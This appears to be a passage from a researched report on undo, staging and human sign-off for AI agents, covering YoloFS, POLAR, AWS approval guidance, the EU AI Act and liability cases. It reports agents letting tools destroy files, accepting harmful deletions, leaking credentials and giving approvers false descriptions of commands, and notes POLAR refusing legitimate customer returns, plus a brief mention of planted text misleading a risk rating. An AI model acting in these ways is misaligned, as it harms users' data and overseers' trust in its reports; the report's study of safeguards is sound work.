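| Compensating action | A further action makes up for the first, as a refund does | The result, after it has happened | It may cost something or fail |

The plan Grigorev now reads before he runs Terraform is a dry run. It would have listed his live course platform among the resources to remove only if he had generated the plan after the agent replaced the state file. Some dry runs also don't show the effect of the commands they list. `make -n` prints the commands a build would run, but if one of them starts a script, the reader sees only the script's name. With a staged change, the person approves the actual result before it takes effect.

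Snapshots often miss some changes. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs every change made with its own file tools so that the user can undo it. The log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also saves a snapshot at every step that modifies files. In *Cordon* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues deliberately made agents' tasks fail and then tried to restore the files with Git. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git restores only the files it tracks, while their own staging system left none.

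### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux, in response to the problems in the 290 reports they had collected. The file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so a deletion has to go through it whether the agent uses `rm` or a Python script.

YoloFS stages every change an agent makes to files. It writes new versions of edited files to a separate store, leaving the originals alone, and only marks deleted files as absent. The agent sees the changed version and can keep working as if the changes were real. At the end, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

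YoloFS also takes a snapshot of the staged files after each command and shows the agent what that command created, modified or deleted. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, which the user can inspect.

Staging can't undo the exposure of a password once an agent has read it, so YoloFS asks the user before sensitive accesses. The user can set a file or folder to allow access, deny it, allow reading only, ask about every access, or ask only about writing. A file or folder without its own setting inherits that of the folder above it. When an access needs approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save an answer as a rule, which then applies to any command that accesses that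 path.

#### Tasks with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects with a routine request in each, such as running a code formatter. The tool needed for each request also destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 projects without being told to look for it. In one, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, found this unusual, and undid the deletion.

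In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the experiment had no users, so it can't show how often they would have done so.

Wu and colleagues extended these projects to 102 dangerous tasks and gave a different model the same summaries and undo commands. The model reversed something in 66 tasks, and only 3 of those ended with a harmful result. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended with a harmful result. Overall, 35.3% of the staged results would have done harm if a user had committed them, compared with 71.6% when the model worked without any safeguard. Showing an agent what it has done therefore helps considerably,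 but if the agent mistakes a harmful result for a correct one, the user has to find the damage.

#### Routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues also tested YoloFS on 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting. They counted an interaction each time the agent had to wait for the user to respond.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
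| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Average interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS produced fewer approval prompts than plain Claude Code, mostly because it produced none for work inside the project, where Claude Code averaged 0.8 per task. Codex produced as few prompts as YoloFS, but its changes inside the project took effect immediately.

The count leaves out the final review, which YoloFS adds to every session. The test program also selected "don't ask again" whenever it could, which real users may not do. The results show that YoloFS interrupts people less during the work, but not that it takes less of their time overall.

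### Looking for a way back first

Staging doesn't help when an agent changes a company's live booking system through tools that act immediately. POLAR, the program by Kang and colleagues that looks for a way to undo a call before allowing it, is meant for such cases. The person who records how each tool can be reversed also gives each entry a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores *w*. A compensating step that loses a share *l*, for example through a cancellation fee, scores

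*w* × (1 − *l*),

and a step with no remedy scores zero. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, a compensating step scores 0.855. POLAR refuses the call if the weakest step in the sequence scores below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, average scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the six models and fell for the two strongest. On the shop tasks, scores fell for five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often refused to process returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are legitimate customer requests but have effects outside the database.

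POLAR's search for a way to undo changes may not explain its gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline's tools offered none, so this version refused nearly every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080. A weak model may do better simply because something stops it from changing bookings. Nobody labelled the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked in the main experiment as harmful or harmless, so its effect on safety is unknown.

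### Staging the build cache deletion

Under YoloFS, the agent could run `rm -rf build_cache` without asking, and the folder would disappear from the agent's view while the sensor readings stayed on the disk. The agent would then see a summary of the deletion but might not react, because it meant to delete the folder. The researcher would be more likely to catch the mistake at the final review if the list of changes named the readings. She would learn no more from "Deleted: build_cache/" than from the original command.

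Staging also lets the researcher test the agent's claim that the next build will recreate the folder. The agent could run the build before the researcher commits anything. The review would then list the rebuilt files as modified or unchanged and the sensor readings as deleted.

In this example, the staged deletion also frees no space, because the original files stay on the disk until the researcher commits. An agent that checks the free space afterwards might conclude that it has to delete more. Testing the promise would require room for about 46 gigabytes of rebuilt files next to the old ones, on a disk that is nearly full.

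### Effects that staging can't hold back

Cordon, the staging system by Chen and colleagues, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task has passed its checks. This works for a report that goes out at the end, but not if the agent needs a reply to continue. Once released, a message can't be recalled. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that undoing work by restoring an earlier state can repeat actions that outsiders have already seen, unless the system has recorded which ones it released. For example, an agent returned to the moment before it sent an email may send the email again.

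**Payments.** A refund returns the money, perhaps minus a fee, but doesn't restore the earlier situation. In the airline data used by Kang and colleagues, a customer who cancels a flight and rebooks it gets a new reservation number and may pay a different price. Under the classes proposed by Waghmare and Sufi, such an action is compensable at best. The refund can also fail, for instance because the seller refuses it.

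Undo commands can't take back a password that an agent has already sent out. When Wu and colleagues tried YoloFS's summaries and undo commands on a wider set of 682 tasks, some involving leaks, 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any safeguard. They attribute this result to credentials that the agent had already sent. The difference is small enough to be chance, and their version left out YoloFS's access questions, which are meant to prevent such leaks. Wu and colleagues' own system cuts the container off from the network while a command runs, so an attempt to send data fails but still appears in the report.

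A colleague may edit a file while the agent's version is still staged, and YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other tools. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes a change final only when no earlier conflicting work on the same resource can still arrive. That presumably protects only against work that the system can detect. It can't account for a colleague who has already ordered equipment based on the agent's figures.

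### Reviewing a recorded effect

At the final review, the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's understanding of what it did, because the file system generates the list of changes. If the agent wrongly believes it deleted only temporary files, the list will still show the other files it deleted. The user still has to work out whether the changes matter, since the list can show that 14 gigabytes of readings are gone but not whether another copy exists.

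The list also has to show what changed inside each file. Wu and colleagues found that their reviewer missed 3 of 51 harmful overwrites when it saw these changes and 10 when it didn't. An overwritten file keeps its name, so if the reviewer can't see the contents, the only clue may be a change in size.

Such detail makes reviews longer. In one performance test by Zhong and colleagues, which involved building the Linux kernel and changing its code, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. The computer committed them in 3.5 seconds. A person who spent one second on each file would need about 28 hours, so a user would skim the list or approve it unread.

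The timing of the review may add to the temptation, because the agent has finished, the user wants the result, and discarding the session would lose the good changes along with the bad. Someone who spots one wrong deletion can have the agent restore the file before committing, but that takes more work than approving the session as it is. Deciding once for a whole session spares people repeated prompts, but if they approve without checking, they approve every change at once. The closest evidence on how well people do this kind of review comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers reviewed an agent's finished code and fixed only 39% of the defects that nothing pointed out to them.

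Software can shorten the list before anyone reads it. Cordon can stop a commit that deletes more files than a set limit, but a build cache may hold thousands of files, so the limit would also stop harmless cleanups. A more useful filter for the researcher would leave out files the build can recreate and put the remaining deletions at the top, so she would see the sensor readings first.

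## Sign-off duties in organisations and in law

The researcher can approve the deletion of `build_cache` on her own computer without telling anyone or recording her reasons. An organisation may want more control when agents work on shared systems. It can require sign-off, in which a named person approves a plan, a change or a batch of actions, usually with a record. It then has to decide who may approve, what they see, how long they have and what goes into the record.

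### Amazon's guidance on sign-off

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, written by Amazon's cloud business for companies that run agents, covers all four decisions.

| Decision | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Who approves | Nobody for operations that only read; one reviewer for low-risk changes; stricter approval, possibly by several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders |
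| What the reviewer sees | The proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the relevant data sources and the possible consequences |
| How long they have | A set time, after which the request goes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system takes a safe default, usually blocking the action |
| What the log contains | The reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation |

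Fixed rules, not a language model, should determine the final risk rating of a request. AWS gives attacks as the reason, since an outsider could plant text that leads a model to rate a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules also help with the agent's unintentional mistakes, because they don't depend on its assessment of the risk.

AWS warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action. In the `build_cache` case, the data sources would be more useful than the agent's reasoning, which would contain the same mistake as its description.

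The tiers specify how many people approve, but the approvers' knowledge matters too. The best person to approve this deletion is the colleague who saved the readings. A senior manager has more authority, but would probably know only what the agent wrote. If two managers read the same false description, the second signature adds little protection.

AWS also advises companies to check their approval records for signs of fatigue, and the recorded times would help with this. However, the recommended log entries don't include what the action changed, so a company that logs only these can find out who approved a deletion but not whether the agent's description of it was true.

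Reviewers may approve a routine operation once for all future cases, but AWS recommends limiting each such approval to a specific command, set of inputs or resource. It advises against approving every operation of a given type, as many Claude Code users have done with broad shell rules.

### What the companies told the US government

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in AI safety and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in its companion report on agents that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both identify approval fatigue as "a core vulnerability". They cite the companies' March 2026 responses to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency.

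Anthropic and Perplexity both recognise fatigue as a problem in their responses, but neither calls it a core vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) calls it "consent fatigue" and presents it as a risk when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It expects oversight to shift towards reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions, but still describes approval of each action as "an important backstop". *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Perplexity's response, discusses fatigue in one paragraph about research needs. Elsewhere, it counts human confirmation among the most mature defences available.

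Bengio and colleagues also report that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reach human reviewers. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise the consultation, which drew more than 80 substantive comments. They report that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta similarly want a person to check consequential actions. Docusign gives the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

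An action's impact and the agent's uncertainty are different reasons to involve a person. A rule based on uncertainty would have let the agent delete `build_cache`, because the agent was not uncertain. Perplexity suggests a risk threshold set by the user. If the agent estimates the risk, this has the same weakness as the threshold in OpenHands. Singapore's government framework for agents instead calls for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. The framework would cover the deletion if the company treated every permanent deletion as irreversible, regardless of the agent's assessment.

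### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's provider must make it possible for the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
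- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. The bias also depends on how a provider designs the system and on the conditions in which a deployer's staff use it, such as their workload. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address these causes. Their doubt about awareness fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers who knew of incidents with agents did not report closer review.

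Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. The law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

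### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a loan applicant to a lender, which then turned the applicant down. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without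 an explanation, because the lender might not be able to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The court's reasoning could extend to cases where an agent recommends which job applicants to reject and a manager nearly always agrees. But that is an inference, because the case concerned a numerical score that one company passed to another. The court didn't say how much a person has to check before a decision stops being automated.

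UK law explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that this test is part of the rules that replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

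For employers, this means that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers. Many employers may not meet this standard. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO examined the use of automated recruitment tools with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

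Authority doesn't help a reviewer who has the wrong facts. Suppose an agent misreads an application and tells a manager that the applicant has no driving licence. The manager has the time and power to overrule the agent, but sees only its summary and rejects the applicant. A court would have to decide whether the manager's involvement was meaningful. The case that it was would be much stronger if the manager had opened the application.

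### Everyday requests outside these rules

These rules normally don't apply to most permission prompts, such as requests to delete a build folder, run tests, install a program, email a colleague or buy a plane ticket for the user. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the UK rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, and a general coding or email agent usually isn't one. The same agent could come under the rules if a company used it to sort job applications.

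The commands that destroyed people's family photographs, legal documents and a course platform were therefore probably all outside these oversight duties. Other duties can still apply after a loss. For example, the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental destruction, so a company whose agent deletes customer records may have to notify the regulator, even if an employee approved the deletion.

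US guidance on cybersecurity incidents fits such accidents less well. Anthropic points out that NIST's definition centres on events that occur "without lawful authority", but an agent that causes harm using access it was given arguably has that authority. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If an employee had approved the deletion, it would be even harder to call it unauthorised, so a company following this definition might never investigate why the employee approved it.

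### Blame and the named approver

Critics argue that oversight duties can make a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight therefore legitimises flawed algorithms without correcting them, and lets agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the employees who operate the system. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The economist Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

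In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the blame for an accident can fall on a human operator, even one who had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts attributed to operator error. A light on the control panel went out when the system told a valve to close, so the operators concluded that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open. The light showed only that the command had been sent, much as an agent's description gives only what the agent expects a command to do.

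The reply to these critics is that without a named approver, responsibility can disappear. Someone who knows that their name will be on a decision has a reason to examine it and may refuse requests they don't understand. A record also helps investigators after an accident, because they can see who approved the action and what that person knew. If the record shows that a company gave one employee 400 requests in a day, with a single reassuring sentence for each, the company will also find it harder to blame that employee.

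Both arguments are plausible, and which one fits a company depends on how it arranges the work. A named approver improves accountability if they have time, authority and some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Without these, the signature mainly identifies someone to blame. Green's evidence comes from government algorithms, which mostly advise officials on decisions about people, so it doesn't show how well sign-off works for agents that delete files or move money.

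### Who answers for an approved mistake

A search found no court ruling, contract term or regulator's statement on who is responsible when a person approves a harmful action because an agent described it wrongly. Bengio and colleagues say that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are "still nascent".

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is partly comparable. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and he relied on that answer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. It also held that the customer did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the correct policy elsewhere on the website.

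A user who believed a false description could argue that they, too, had no duty to check it against the command below. But a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and unlike a customer service chat, a permission prompt is meant to make the user check something. The comparison also helps outsiders more than the approver. If an employee approves an agent's message containing a false promise to a customer, the customer can hold the company responsible without first establishing whether the employee or the agent was at fault.

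The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some users who lose data. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation if a defective product destroys their data, but not if they use the data for professional purposes, so family photographs could qualify but the researcher's sensor readings would not. A court can also reduce the compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the loss. It is not yet settled whether pressing Yes on a false description counts as fault, or whether one mistaken description makes an agent defective.

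Voluntary guidance may influence how courts answer such questions. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a published NIST standard for agents would become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and would also be used in insurance and government contracts. If the standard required companies to show reviewers the likely consequences of an action, a company that had shown only the agent's own one-sentence description would have a weaker defence. But to use the standard in court, the injured person would need a record of what the reviewer saw.
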